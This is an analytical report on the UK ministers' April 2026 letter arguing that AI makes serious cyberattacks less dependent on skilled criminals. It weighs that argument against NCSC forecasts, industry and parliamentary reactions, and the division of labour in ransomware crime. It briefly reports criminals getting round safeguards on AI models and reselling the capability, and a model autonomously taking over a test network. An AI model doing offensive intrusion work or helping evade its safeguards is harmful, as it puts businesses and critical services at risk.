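# The UK ministers' argument of April 2026 that AI ends cyberattacks' reliance on a few skilled attackers

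## The ministers' letter and the argument in it

A cyberattack is an attempt to enter or disrupt computer systems without the owner's permission. Criminals attack for money, often with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. States attack to spy or to cause disruption. On 15 April 2026, Liz Kendall, the UK's Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, and Dan Jarvis, its security minister, published an open letter to business leaders about how artificial intelligence (AI) is changing this threat. In *AI cyber threats*, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) argued that serious attacks had long depended on a few experts, that AI was starting to do the experts' work, and that companies of every kind should expect attacks.

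The letter came a week after the American AI company Anthropic announced a model called Mythos. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government body that tests advanced models, had found Mythos better at attacking computer systems than any model it had assessed before. *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026), a notice from the technology trade association techUK, reports that the letter coincided with a separate one in the Financial Times by Richard Horne. Horne heads the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber security authority and part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. IT Security Guru's *UK Government Sound Alarm Over AI Security Risk* (2026) conflated the two letters, describing the open letter as a joint one from ministers and the NCSC. Only Kendall and Jarvis signed it, and their wording differs from Horne's in important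 ways.

### Vulnerabilities, exploits and the models that find them

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what the owner did not allow. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability. Finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it are separate tasks, and a person can know that a flaw exists without having a working way to use it.

A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know of or has not yet fixed, so even customers who install every update the day it appears have no fix for it. Once the maker issues a fix, the flaw becomes a known vulnerability, and attackers must look for systems that have not been updated. Finding those systems takes far less expertise than discovering a new vulnerability, which is one reason to be careful about what "expertise" covers in the ministers' argument.

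A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An AI agent is a model connected to tools so that it can carry out many steps towards a goal by itself. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a flaw still has to know what to do with the explanation, whereas an agent can run a program, read the result and try something else, and the person in charge of it may not need to follow every step.

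### The argument, step by step

In the letter's central paragraph, Kendall and Jarvis wrote that the most serious attacks had for years relied on "a small number of highly skilled criminals". This was changing because new AI models "are becoming capable of doing work that previously required rare expertise". They described this work as finding weaknesses in software and writing the code to exploit them, at a speed and scale that would have been impossible a year earlier. Later in the letter, they wrote that criminals would go beyond government systems and critical infrastructure and "target ordinary companies, of every size, in every sector".

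Laid out in order, with the missing links put in, the reasoning runs like this:

1. The most serious attacks have relied on a small number of highly skilled criminals. (Stated.)
2. AI models are becoming able to do the work that required those criminals' expertise. (Stated.)
3. People with less skill will get hold of such models and manage to use them. (Assumed.)
4. Lack of expertise was what kept those people from mounting serious attacks. (Assumed.)
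5. Criminals will therefore attack firms "of every size". (Conclusion.)

The ministers stated neither assumption, but this version of the argument depends on both. If only the developers and a vetted list of customers have the capable models, AI can do an expert's work without increasing the number of attackers. And if would-be criminals lack something other than know-how, such as a way to collect and launder a ransom, a country where the police will leave them alone, or any real wish to carry out attacks, giving them expertise would change little.

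The security technologist Bruce Schneier supplies much of what the ministers left out in his July 2026 essay, *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*. He distinguishes skill, which is knowing how to do something, from ability, which is being in a position to get it done. Schneier argues that for most of history nobody had one without the other, until computers separated the two. His example is the "script kiddie", who runs attack tools written by someone else and understands very little of what they do. The number of potential attackers grew as those tools spread, and Schneier expects AI to increase it much faster.

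He expects unskilled people to obtain such AI. He writes that smaller models that people can run on their own computers are just as good as those of the leading companies, and will circulate without safeguards, the measures a developer uses to refuse, block or monitor harmful requests. This claim is stronger than the argument requires, because a freely available model could lag well behind the leading companies' models and still be good enough to attack a poorly defended firm.

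Schneier also thinks scarce skill protected people partly because the training behind it instilled a professional code. Doctors know how to poison and engineers know how to bring down bridges, but their long training also teaches them not to. People who gain the ability without the training never pick up the code. I think one could object, on the ministers' behalf, that hacking was never much like medicine in this respect, since their argument starts from a group of highly skilled people who turned to crime anyway. Schneier also grants that all of these models work better when skilled people use them, so on his account experts keep an advantage even as beginners gain.

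The ministers' conclusion could also follow without any new attackers. The same skilled criminals could hand the slow parts of the job to AI agents and attack many more victims. A small manufacturer's ransom would never have justified a week of an expert's time, but it might justify an hour. The ministers' phrase "speed and scale" fits this reading, in which expertise is still scarce, at least as well as it fits a wave of beginners. If beginners are arriving, investigators should find serious attacks by people with no record of being able to carry them out, whereas if experts are getting more done, the same established groups should have longer lists of victims.

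One passage of the letter fits poorly with the ministers' argument. In their advice, they write that most successful attacks "exploit simple weaknesses" such as outdated software and weak passwords. Those attacks never needed rare expertise. This does not strictly contradict the argument, because the most serious attacks can be different ones. But criminals with modest skills could attack a small firm with weak passwords long before 2026, so the warning to ordinary companies may be sound even if the ministers are wrong that AI ends the reliance on a few skilled attackers. This also helps explain why they could recommend the same measures as before AI. They presented the urgency as new, citing AISI's estimate that the models' cyber capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously.

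### What the wording commits the ministers to

Kendall and Jarvis wrote about criminals and left states out. Less than a week later, Horne told the CYBERUK conference in Glasgow that most of the nationally significant incidents his teams were handling came, directly or indirectly, from nation states, as The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reported. If the letter's opening premise is meant to describe all serious attacks on the country, it misses what the NCSC took to be the larger part. Jarvis (2026) named hostile states alongside criminal gangs in *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026*. The most likely explanation for the omission is the letter's audience, since company directors worry more about extortion than espionage. Still, the argument applies less to states with large intelligence services, because they already employ experts and AI mostly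 gives them more of what they have.

The ministers write that models "are becoming capable" of the experts' work. This describes a trend, and does not commit the ministers to the view that a model can already carry out a whole serious attack, or that criminals already have one that can. The work they list is also only part of an attack. Someone still has to pick a victim, get from the first compromised machine to the ones that matter, take or lock the data, and make money from the attack.

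Kendall and Jarvis never mention beginners, amateurs or less-skilled attackers in their letter. Other government statements at the time were more explicit. IT Security Guru summarised Horne's Financial Times letter as a warning that AI would lower the barrier to entry for less-skilled attackers. Horne also wrote on the NCSC's website that AI reduces the time, skill and resources needed to identify exploitable weaknesses, according to Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats*. A week after signing the ministers' letter, Jarvis told his Glasgow audience that AI "is lowering the barrier to entry for our adversaries". It is therefore reasonable to infer that the ministers had less-skilled attackers in mind.

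In their letter, the ministers claim that serious attacks are coming to depend less on rare human expertise. Some readers went further and concluded that almost anyone with an AI model can now mount a serious attack. Muhammad Yahya Patel, an adviser at the security company Huntress, made this stronger claim in comments to IT Security Guru. He said that "virtually anyone with access to an advanced AI model" could now replicate attacks that once took specialist criminals, and that the barrier to launching a damaging attack "has collapsed".

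Evidence can support the letter's claim without supporting the stronger one. If a model halves the time an experienced attacker needs to write an exploit, serious attacks depend less on rare expertise, but a beginner may be no closer to carrying one out. A single convincing case of a novice using AI to do serious damage would also support the letter's claim, but it would take many such cases, involving ordinary people, to make "virtually anyone" a fair description.

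### The NCSC's forecasts of 2024 and 2025

The government had considered the idea before the letter. The NCSC had published two formal assessments of AI and cyberattacks, and both use fixed probability terms for many of their judgements. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives the range for each term: "unlikely" means roughly 25 to 35 per cent, "realistic possibility" 40 to just under 50, "likely" 55 to 75, "highly likely" 80 to 90, and "almost certain" 95 or more. Analysts use words because most of their judgements do not rest on quantitative data, so the ranges show how sure the analysts were rather than measured frequencies.

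The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published on 24 January 2024, sorted attackers into three groups by skill and estimated the uplift each would get over two years. Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with AI than without it. The least skilled group, which included opportunistic criminals, hackers for hire and politically motivated "hacktivists", stood to gain most in phishing and password theft, where AI writes the deceptive messages. The estimate for this group was no uplift in moving through a network after the first break-in.

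The assessment is less clear about the work that the ministers later singled out, because its text and table do not fully agree. According to the text, vulnerability research and exploit development would continue to rely on human expertise in the near term, and any limited uplift was "highly likely" to go only to people who were already capable. Yet the table lists a moderate uplift in malware and exploits for novices and only a minimal one for organised crime groups. The words "from low base" beside the novices' entry probably explain some of the difference, because a person who could write nothing gains from almost any help. The analysts also expected organised groups to pass AI-enabled tools down to novices.

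The analysts later listed expertise, equipment, time and money as crucial for advanced uses of AI, but saw a "realistic possibility", meaning slightly worse than even odds, that these would matter less as more sophisticated models spread. This forecast came more than two years before the ministers' letter and is close to its claim. The analysts made it conditional on no significant breakthrough in "transformative" AI, and warned that such a breakthrough could change the outlook for malware and zero-day exploits.

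Officials were already weighing the same findings differently. In the NCSC's press release that day, Lindy Cameron, then its chief executive, called the use of AI in attacks "evolutionary not revolutionary". In the same release, James Babbage of the National Crime Agency said that AI services "lower barriers to entry, increasing the number of cyber criminals", a point the ministers would later leave unstated.

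The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published on 7 May 2025, forecast that the most significant development would come from AI-assisted vulnerability research and exploit development, which is the work named in the letter. It also forecast that AI-enabled tools would give a wider range of state and non-state actors the capability to break into systems. Skilled criminals would find ways around the safeguards on available models, package the result and sell it "as a service" to novices, who would use it for opportunistic information gathering and disruption. In this account, attacks would still rely on a few experts to supply the tools, although the person launching an attack might know very little.

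The table sets the NCSC's judgements beside the corresponding parts of the ministers' argument.

| Part of the argument | NCSC, January 2024 | NCSC, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI does the experts' work | Sophisticated uses "highly likely" (80–90%) to stay with actors who have expertise, data and resources | Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely" (25–35%) to 2027 |
| Less-skilled people obtain it | "Almost certain" (95% or more) that capable groups will sell AI-enabled tools to anyone willing to pay | "Highly likely" (80–90%) that AI-enabled tools widen access to intrusion capability |
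| Expertise stops being the limit | "Realistic possibility" (40% to just under 50%) that expertise and resources matter less over time | Skilled actors "will need to remain in the loop" (no separate probability) |
| More attacks follow | Greater volume and impact "almost certain" (95% or more) over two years | AI "almost certain" (95% or more) to keep making parts of intrusions more effective, and so attacks more frequent and intense |

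The NCSC was most confident that tools would spread and attacks would increase, and least willing to say that skilled people would become dispensable. Kendall and Jarvis focused on this last point. Their letter does not contradict the 2025 assessment, because a model can take over much of an expert's work while an expert still directs the attack. But it gives no probabilities and, beyond an expectation of rapid progress over the next year, no dates, so it is much harder to check than the earlier forecasts. In the ministers' favour, the 2025 analysts had warned that "technical surprise is likely", and Mythos arrived eleven months later.

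Two later NCSC judgements extend the sequence to 2028. In June 2026, according to The Record's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure* (2026), the agency thought it "highly likely" that by then attackers would use AI tools against known weaknesses in ageing infrastructure technology. In November it applied the same term to AI-powered malware in ransomware attacks on critical infrastructure, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* reported. Neither forecast, as reported, depends on how skilled the attackers are. Alongside the November forecast, the NCSC said that no use of AI it had observed in real attacks had enabled a new class of attack, according to techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* (2026). This finding is compatible with the letter's claim, which concerns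 how much expertise an attack takes, because AI could make familiar kinds of attack easier without enabling new ones.

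## How industry bodies and commentators responded

Most of the business groups that answered the ministers' letter agreed that the threat was growing and repeated the letter's advice, but did not address its argument about attackers' skill. The idea that AI puts serious attacks within reach of less-skilled people spread mainly through paraphrases that were stronger than what Kendall and Jarvis had written. Critics of the idea were mostly writing about Anthropic's Mythos model and never mentioned the letter.

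### Business groups and law firms

The day after the letter, techUK wrote that the industry had anticipated for years that AI could transform cyber security, with both benefits and risks. But it said people could now find vulnerabilities faster and at greater scale. Kendall and Jarvis had said in their central sentence that AI was starting to do experts' work and was doing it very fast, but techUK addressed only the speed.

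The Confederation of British Industry (CBI), which represents employers, gave the letter its warmest endorsement. In the CBI's *Building cyber resilience*, Naomi Weir, its director for technology and innovation, said the letter "reflects what businesses experience on the ground", namely that AI is accelerating cyber risk. Her statement is hard to use as evidence that attackers now need less skill. She gave no figures, and although firms can report more attacks or more convincing scam emails, they rarely learn how much an attacker knew or whether an AI model helped.

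The Institute of Directors' (IoD) article *Board Cyber Warning* reproduces the letter's passage about highly skilled criminals in full, without comment. It also cites a survey of IoD members in which 58.4 per cent of respondents said they worried about cyber security, almost level with the 58.8 per cent who worried about a global slowdown. But the survey dates from November 2025, five months before the letter and soon after an attack stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for five weeks. The attack probably did more than AI to raise the figure.

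Only the independent retailers' association, Bira, told its members outright that attackers now need less skill. It wrote that AI tools allow people with limited expertise to carry out attacks that once took significant resources and specialist knowledge. Bira attributed this to the government's letter, but the letter contains no such statement. John Halliday, Bira's marketing lead, made a slightly different claim, that AI makes sophisticated attacks "cheap, fast and scalable". That could be true even if the attackers were the same experts as before, now reaching more targets. The difference hardly matters to a shopkeeper deciding whether to turn on software updates, which may be why Bira did not dwell on it.

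The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) argued that the ministers' letter and the NCSC's governance materials effectively set a benchmark for what a reasonably diligent director should know and act on. It tied this to section 174 of the Companies Act 2006, which requires directors to exercise reasonable care, skill and diligence. If so, the letter could have legal consequences even if its account of attackers is wrong, because a director who ignored it would find it harder to plead ignorance after an attack. Another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard (2026), advised clients to weigh the cost of extra security against the benefit and said that a clear view of the threat was vital to that decision, so clients following its advice would need to know whether the ministers were right.

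### Companies that sell protection

Security companies were more willing to discuss attackers' skill. Muhammad Yahya Patel of Huntress went furthest, claiming that "virtually anyone" with an advanced model could replicate specialist attacks. At the time, Anthropic had given Mythos to about 40 American technology companies, according to the IoD, so the model behind the letter was not widely available. Patel may have been thinking of models already on general sale. But in his comments to IT Security Guru, he stressed AISI's estimate that cyber capabilities were doubling every four months, which measures how fast the models improve and doesn't show how much a user still has to know. He cited no case of a novice carrying out such an attack.

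Oliver Simonnet, a researcher at the security company CultureAI, was closer to the ministers' view. He told the same outlet that although models might not invent new techniques, they "compress years of technical expertise into something far more accessible and efficient". This supports the letter's claim but doesn't imply that a beginner can carry out an entire attack.

Charlotte Wilson of Check Point said that AI was making attacks more advanced and far easier to carry out at scale. Rowe's *Ministers on AI threats* reproduced a longer version of her comments, in which she added that AI had made the previous year's major supply-chain breaches more sophisticated and more damaging, and pointed to Jaguar Land Rover. She offered no evidence that AI played a part in any of them. When Jarvis used the Jaguar Land Rover attack as an example in his speech a week later, he did not attribute it to AI.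 Jamie Akhtar, chief executive of CyberSmart, cited his company's finding that firms which manage other companies' IT ranked emerging AI threats as their most pressing concern. The survey measured what people fear, and it too predates the letter.

All four companies sell security products or services, and customers are more likely to buy if they believe that anyone can attack. That is a reason to ask the companies for evidence, though it does not make them wrong. NCC Group, another security company, was more cautious. It told boards to take Mythos seriously without overreacting to the hype, and pointed out that many of the major breaches of recent years involved deceiving people, not zero-days. A criminal who persuades an employee to hand over a password does not need to find software flaws, so a model that finds them replaces no skill that the criminal used.

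### How the claim hardened in paraphrase

Kendall and Jarvis hedged their central paragraph, but others often dropped the hedges when they restated it. Some of the clearest examples are in *UK Government Warns Businesses on Growing AI Cyber Threats*, an article by Thomas Murray, a consultancy that advises investors, and in *3 steps businesses must take to avoid AI cyberattacks*, a report in the newspaper Eastern Eye. The table compares these and other versions with the ministers' wording.

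| Kendall and Jarvis | Paraphrase | Where |
|---|---|---|
| The most serious attacks relied on a few skilled criminals, and "that is now shifting" | Attacks are "no longer limited to a small number of highly skilled criminals" | Bira |
| Models "are becoming capable of doing work that previously required rare expertise" | "AI models are now skilled hackers" | Thomas Murray |
| The work is finding weaknesses and "writing the code to exploit them" | Models can generate exploit code "without human expertise" | Eastern Eye |
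| The same two tasks | Models are also becoming capable of "launching sophisticated cyber attacks" | Bira |
| Nothing about attackers with little skill | "Virtually anyone with access to an advanced AI model" can replicate expert attacks | Patel, in IT Security Guru |

Several of these versions described a change still under way as complete. Thomas Murray's article, for example, correctly reports that the situation "is now changing", but in the next sentence states that models "can now do the job of skilled hackers". Bira also dropped the words "most serious", which made its sentence wrong about the past, because ordinary attacks on shops never depended on a handful of experts.

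The responses also widened the range of tasks, adding launching an attack to the two that Kendall and Jarvis named. The largest inference was from what models can do to what people with little skill can do with them. Readers who made it were probably filling in a step that the ministers had left out, and other official statements helped them do so. For instance, Bira's reference to resources and specialist knowledge is close to a sentence in Horne's companion letter to the Financial Times about weaknesses that once took attackers "more time, skill or resource" to identify. Bira may have merged the two letters.

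Other outlets reported the claim less precisely and did not add support for it. Digital Watch's *AI-driven cyber threats prompt UK warning to businesses* linked the rare expertise to speed and scale, which wrongly implies that experts once worked as fast as the new models. Quinn's *UK Ministers Sound Alarm Over “Superhacker” AIs* quoted the letter accurately, but the ministers never used the word that its headline puts in quotation marks. Quinn also thought the warning might have come late, and cited figures on deepfake fraud and the poisoning of AI training data. Both are real problems, but neither shows whether breaking into a company takes less expertise than it did.

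Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government* kept the ministers' phrases "becoming capable" and "now shifting", which describe a change still under way. Its report was just as urgent, so other responses did not need to state the claim more firmly than the ministers had.

### Commentary prompted by Mythos

Several writers made much the same argument as the ministers, but based it on Mythos alone. *How Claude's Mythos AI model may cause security issues for your money*, an analysis for the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, opens with the premise that skill was for years one of the biggest barriers to serious cybercrime. It adds, as the letter does not, that ransomware gangs and services selling ready-made attacks had already lowered this barrier somewhat. The Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, all security organisations,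 wrote in a joint report that the "cost and capability floor to exploit discovery is dropping", according to SC Magazine UK's *Cybersecurity implications of Claude Mythos explored by US, UK*. This claim covers only finding exploits and is more precise than most paraphrases of the letter. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also starts from Anthropic's announcement.

By the end of April, the reaction to Mythos had split into two camps, which the cybercrime researcher Jonathan Lusthaus (2026), in *Mythical Threats*, called the "hype merchants" and the sceptics. The first camp included AI companies, their advocates and independent people who were genuinely impressed. The second included experts who had dismissed the Mythos release as a "nothingburger". Lusthaus joins neither camp in the opening of his post, which is the only part that is free to read, although his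 reference to the model's "supposed power" leans towards the sceptics.

The more careful commentators fit neither camp. In The Record's article on the letter, *UK warns businesses to address cyber risks amid Anthropic AI panic*, Ciaran Martin, an Oxford professor and the NCSC's first chief executive, said AISI's evaluation of Mythos showed AI's hacking abilities accelerating even faster than people had thought. He also compared Mythos to a striker who is brilliant against teams with no goalkeeper and has yet to face a great one, because AISI's test networks had no security staff trying to stop the attack. This is a good reason to doubt that the model could replace the experts behind an attack on a bank. It is less reassuring for the small companies the ministers were addressing, many of which have no security staff either. Schneier, who in a later essay expected AI to multiply the number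 of potential attackers, warned in the same article that early claims risked overstating the immediate threat from Mythos.

James Lewis made the fullest case that Mythos changes less than people feared, in an article for CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis. He sorts attackers into three groups:

- The leading cyber powers, including Russia, China, the US, the UK and Israel, have in his view had abilities like those of Mythos for some time, at greater expense.
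- Advanced criminal groups, mainly Russian-speaking, already have all the capability they need, so AI will mostly lower their costs and let them do more.
- Everyone else, meaning states without dedicated hacking units and criminals without resources, will benefit most.

Lewis argues that the first two groups already succeed so often that any additional losses they cause are likely to be marginal. He gives no figures for their success rate, and says only that the major intelligence powers have "likely" had such abilities. Despite his dismissive tone, he is closer to the ministers on the third group. He expects a surge in cybercrime because more criminals will be able to find vulnerabilities and build working exploits, which is the step Kendall and Jarvis left unstated. He is less alarmed than they are because he thinks the extra crime would be damaging and expensive but would not threaten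 anyone's existence.

Lewis predicts that if Mythos makes cybercrime more profitable, people will invest more in it and there will be a temporary shortage of cybercrime talent. This also counts against the stronger claim, because criminals would have no reason to compete for talent if anyone with a model could do the work. His article makes most sense if AI makes one part of an attack easier and so raises demand for people who can do the rest.

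In *Beyond the Hype*, a commentary for the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl reject an assumption the ministers' argument depends on, that a lack of expertise was what held criminals back. They identify security marketers as the source of the claim about lower barriers and do not mention the ministers' letter. They argue that new business models have driven cybercrime more than new technology has. When ransomware took off in the late 2010s, the gangs used many elements that had been common in banking malware for nearly a decade. They became rich by extorting organisations instead of individuals, dividing the work among specialists and collecting payment in cryptocurrency.

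They also say the gangs are not short of victims. When the group Cl0p exploited a single vulnerability in MOVEit, a file-transfer product, it compromised data relating to more than a thousand victims, and there were signs that it struggled to manage so many. A model that finds more vulnerabilities would give such a gang more potential victims, when it already has plenty.

This is a strong objection to the ministers' argument that established gangs will use AI to break into many more companies. It is a weaker objection to their argument about newcomers, because nearly all of the evidence comes from groups that had already succeeded. Someone who wanted to extort a company but never worked out how to get in would not appear in the history of ransomware. Managing a thousand victims is also largely office work, which AI might do too. Lyne and MacColl themselves expect AI's first effects to come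 after the break-in, in sorting through stolen data for material to use against the victim.

In RUSI's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, Aybars Tuncdogan compares AI to the automated hacking tools of the 2000s, such as Metasploit. Those tools prompted similar fears, he writes, but did not make hacking effortless for everyone. Attackers and defenders both adopted them, and human skill still mattered above the new baseline. Schneier sees a growing number of script kiddies using the same kind of tools. Both could be right if the tools brought in many petty attackers but serious attacks still required people who understood what they were doing. Tuncdogan's account is the harder one for the ministers to answer, since they were writing about the most serious attacks. The precedent may not hold for AI, though, because users of the 2000s tools had to decide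 each step themselves, while Tuncdogan acknowledges that AI agents increasingly go from finding a flaw to trying to exploit it with little guidance.

Ben Collier of the University of Edinburgh presented a study of cybercrime forums between ChatGPT's release in 2022 and the end of 2025 at the annual London showcase of the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security. Many aspiring criminals were experimenting with AI coding tools, but most lacked the basic technical skills to use them effectively for crime, according to Computer Weekly's *Cyber experts take an optimistic view of AI-powered hacking*. The study is better evidence against the "virtually anyone" claim than any of the arguments from history, although it ends about three months before Anthropic announced Mythos.

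### How officials and Parliament used the argument

Michael Brunton-Spall, a cyber security official in Kendall's department, was the first official to explain the letter in Parliament, and his account was more modest than the ministers'. He appeared before a House of Lords committee on 16 April. According to the National Resilience Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), a transcript that the witnesses had not yet had the chance to correct, he said that Mythos had taken over a deliberately vulnerable test network by itself. He added that this did not mean models could attack networks without human direction or existing access. Against well-secured networks, he said, the model "accelerates existing capability", and the change was in the pace of attacks. techUK had also accepted this part of the ministers' argument.

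Oliver Neuberger of the consultancy Accenture, giving evidence beside him, said that AI lowers the barrier to entry for attackers. His main example was research on a target before an attack. AI automates this research, so an attacker can write to every employee of a company at once instead of only its chief executive. The barrier in this example is labour rather than skill, and removing it helps an experienced criminal at least as much as a beginner.

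On 21 April Natalie Black, a director at the communications regulator Ofcom, wrote to operators of essential services, reminding them of their security duties. In *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI*, Black (2026) cited Kendall and Jarvis's letter for the points that the challenge went beyond one company and that capabilities would rise quickly. She mentioned the scale and speed of threats but not the ministers' argument about expertise. She also wrote that AISI had found Mythos "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities, where the ministers had written "substantially more capable at cyber offence". Black still called this a clear escalation, and her demands on the operators did not depend on who might attack them.

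Jarvis himself left the skill argument out of a written answer that day, although an MP had asked specifically about criminals' use of AI. *Cybercrime* (Jarvis, 2026) cited the letter on the models' growing speed and scale, then relied on the NCSC's May 2025 forecast that AI-enabled tools would "highly likely" reach a wider range of attackers, including criminals. This was the safer choice for a formal answer to Parliament because the forecast, unlike the letter, included a stated probability.

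Jarvis was much bolder in his CYBERUK speech the next day. As evidence that AI was lowering the barrier to entry, he cited the thousands of zero-days that Mythos had found in testing, some of which human experts had missed for more than two decades. Those results show what the model can do in its developer's hands, but lowering the barrier would also require less capable adversaries to get hold of such a model and use it well. Jarvis used the argument to ask AI companies to help the government build national cyber defences, a request that went well beyond the letter's advice on passwords and updates. He also announced £90 million for cyber resilience and a pledge for large organisations to sign.

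Baroness Lloyd, the cyber security minister, said in the accompanying press release, *Call to action for AI companies to work with UK Government*, that AI "is giving attackers capabilities" that would have seemed extraordinary a year earlier. The letter had described what models were becoming able to do, so within a week the government was also making the stronger claim that attackers were already benefiting. Horne was more restrained that day, telling Sky News that the new models were "not finding new attacks" and were only exposing more vulnerabilities (Manthorpe, 2026, *UK's top cybersecurity chief warns against AI threats*).

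In later written answers, ministers mentioned the letter only as one of the steps the government had taken. Narayan (2026), in *Cybersecurity*, told MPs on 28 April that the government had written to urge businesses to strengthen their resilience, and Lloyd (2026), in *Cybersecurity*, gave peers much the same account a month later. Neither repeated the claim about a few skilled criminals.

When members of the House of Lords questioned the government about AI and national security on 16 June, they asked about Britain's dependence on American models and whether AISI should have the power to block a release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). They did not press ministers on the argument about skilled attackers. The minister replied that many basic security measures would inhibit the new models' effectiveness, which was also the letter's practical message. In July parliamentarians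 complained that the government's cyber security bill had an "AI-shaped hole in it" (Howse, *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn*, 2026), a complaint that does not depend on how skilled attackers are.

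## Whether serious attacks depended on a few skilled criminals

Kendall and Jarvis gave no evidence for their opening premise, that the most serious attacks had relied on a small number of highly skilled criminals. The premise could mean that few people can find zero-days and write attack tools, that few can take over a large company's network once they are inside it, or that few carry out serious attacks at all. The first can be true without the third, because many criminals can buy or rent tools that only a few could write.

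### How criminals divide the work

The National Crime Agency (NCA) leads Britain's investigations into organised crime. In September 2023, it and the NCSC published *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*, a paper that describes in detail who does what in a ransomware attack.

An attack usually starts with someone collecting ways into computers in bulk, with no particular victim in mind. They steal passwords using malware rented by the month, or search the internet for machines with known vulnerabilities. Access brokers buy these entry points, check that they work and look up the companies behind them in business records to judge what each might pay. The brokers often sell to an "affiliate", a criminal who rents ransomware from the group that developed it. The affiliate enters the network, takes control of as much of it as possible, copies data and locks the files. Many developers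 also provide a chat service for negotiating with the victim and a website for publishing the stolen data. If the victim pays, launderers split the cryptocurrency into smaller sums, pass it through several exchanges and turn it into ordinary money.

One person can do several of these jobs, but nobody has to do them all. The table shows how criminals got each kind of expertise they lacked, according to the NCSC and NCA.

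| Role | Expertise | How other criminals obtained it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Writing ransomware and running the service around it | Renting it for a share of the ransom (about 45% until shortly before the paper), or buying the code, in one case for $2,000 |
| Access broker | Working out which entry points lead to companies worth extorting | Paying thousands of dollars for access to a company |
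| Affiliate | Taking over a network after the break-in | Hiring: the Conti group paid most of its operators a salary and commission |
| Launderer | Hiding where cryptocurrency came from | Paying mixing services or using complicit exchanges |

The developers' share had been falling by 2023. The NCSC and NCA attribute this to competition between ransomware services, and say that developers took a smaller share because affiliates had become more skilled and did more of the work. They also write that ransomware is not technically hard to code. If the trade had depended on a few brilliant programmers, one would expect their share to rise over time. The falling share suggests that developers were less scarce than people who could get through a company's network and do enough damage to make it pay.

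The attack on Royal Mail, the British postal company, shows that a ransomware developer may have little to do with a serious attack. Public reports blamed LockBit, a ransomware service, but an affiliate would have obtained access to the company's systems and used it. LockBit denied responsibility until it worked out which affiliate had carried out the attack.

This arrangement also makes the ministers' premise hard to test by counting attackers. The NCSC and NCA say investigators often cannot attribute an incident to a single party because they can't tell which criminal did which part. Counts of victims by ransomware brand show which services were popular but give little indication of how many people used them.

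### Expertise for rent before AI

In his foreword to the same paper, Tom Tugendhat, then security minister, wrote that because criminals could rent ransomware, "an advanced knowledge of computing is no longer needed" to cause havoc. Jarvis held the same post when he signed the letter two and a half years later, and the letter dates the change to the new AI models. The two ministers disagree about when expertise stopped being necessary, unless they had different attacks in mind.

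Other officials had also reported the change early. James Babbage of the NCA wrote in the 2023 paper that specialisation, rented ransomware and easy-to-use tools had already lowered barriers to entry. In January 2024, he said that AI services lower them. The NCSC (2024) wrote in its annual review that advanced intrusion tools were "lowering the barrier for entry to criminals and states alike", and treated this as a separate development from AI.

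Expertise also spread by means other than renting. Leaks of the Conti and LockBit 3.0 code let any criminal use it. Affiliates also rely on products that legitimate security testers and system administrators use every day, which the police cannot simply shut down as they might a criminal service. The automated hacking tools of the 2000s, which Tuncdogan compared to AI, also spread expertise.

Exploits spread in a similar way. When a software maker releases a fix, skilled people can study it to find the flaw. According to the NCSC and NCA, in most cases a working exploit was circulating on criminal forums in less than a week. Ransomware criminals then bought it or adapted published code. They had plenty of time to use it. Microsoft fixed a set of flaws in its Exchange email servers in February 2023, but from June about 10 per cent of the servers in one worldwide count, around 700 machines,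 still lacked the fix.

But Tugendhat's foreword overstates what the rest of the paper supports. The paper says that criminals who simply buy ransomware code tend to be smaller, less skilled groups, which are less likely to extract large ransoms from big businesses and often lack the connections to join a more profitable operation. It adds that many criminals are not experts at conducting attacks and cannot use the available tools effectively. So renting let many more people attempt extortion, but skilled criminals probably still carried out most of the successful attacks on the largest victims.

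### The case for a small number of experts

The ministers' premise has some official support. The NCSC and NCA wrote that organised groups such as Evil Corp had traditionally carried out most of the serious attacks. These groups ran like companies, with offices, salaries, holidays and sick pay. This account is close to the ministers' wording, though such groups have more people than "a small number" suggests. In the same passage, the NCSC and NCA added that rented ransomware now allowed smaller groups, working together, to have a large impact.

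In 2014 the head of cybercrime at Europol, the European Union's police agency, estimated that there were roughly a hundred leading cybercriminals worldwide. That estimate is now twelve years old and predates the boom in rented ransomware. Even if it was right, a hundred people could supply a great many customers.

Conti's troubles in early 2022 show how much a large gang can depend on one person. Its leader appears to have left with most of the money for wages, and the remaining members had to disband temporarily. The NCA linked about $95 million to a cryptocurrency wallet associated with him. The others still knew how to break into companies but lacked cash, so an AI model that could write exploits would not have solved their problem.

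Few criminals have used zero-days, and the main exception the NCSC and NCA give is Cl0p, the gang that struggled to manage its victims after the MOVEit attack. Few people look for zero-days partly because few criminals need them. Finding them is expensive, and many companies leave known flaws open that criminals can use instead. For most ransomware gangs before 2026, an AI model that found zero-days would have been convenient but not necessary.

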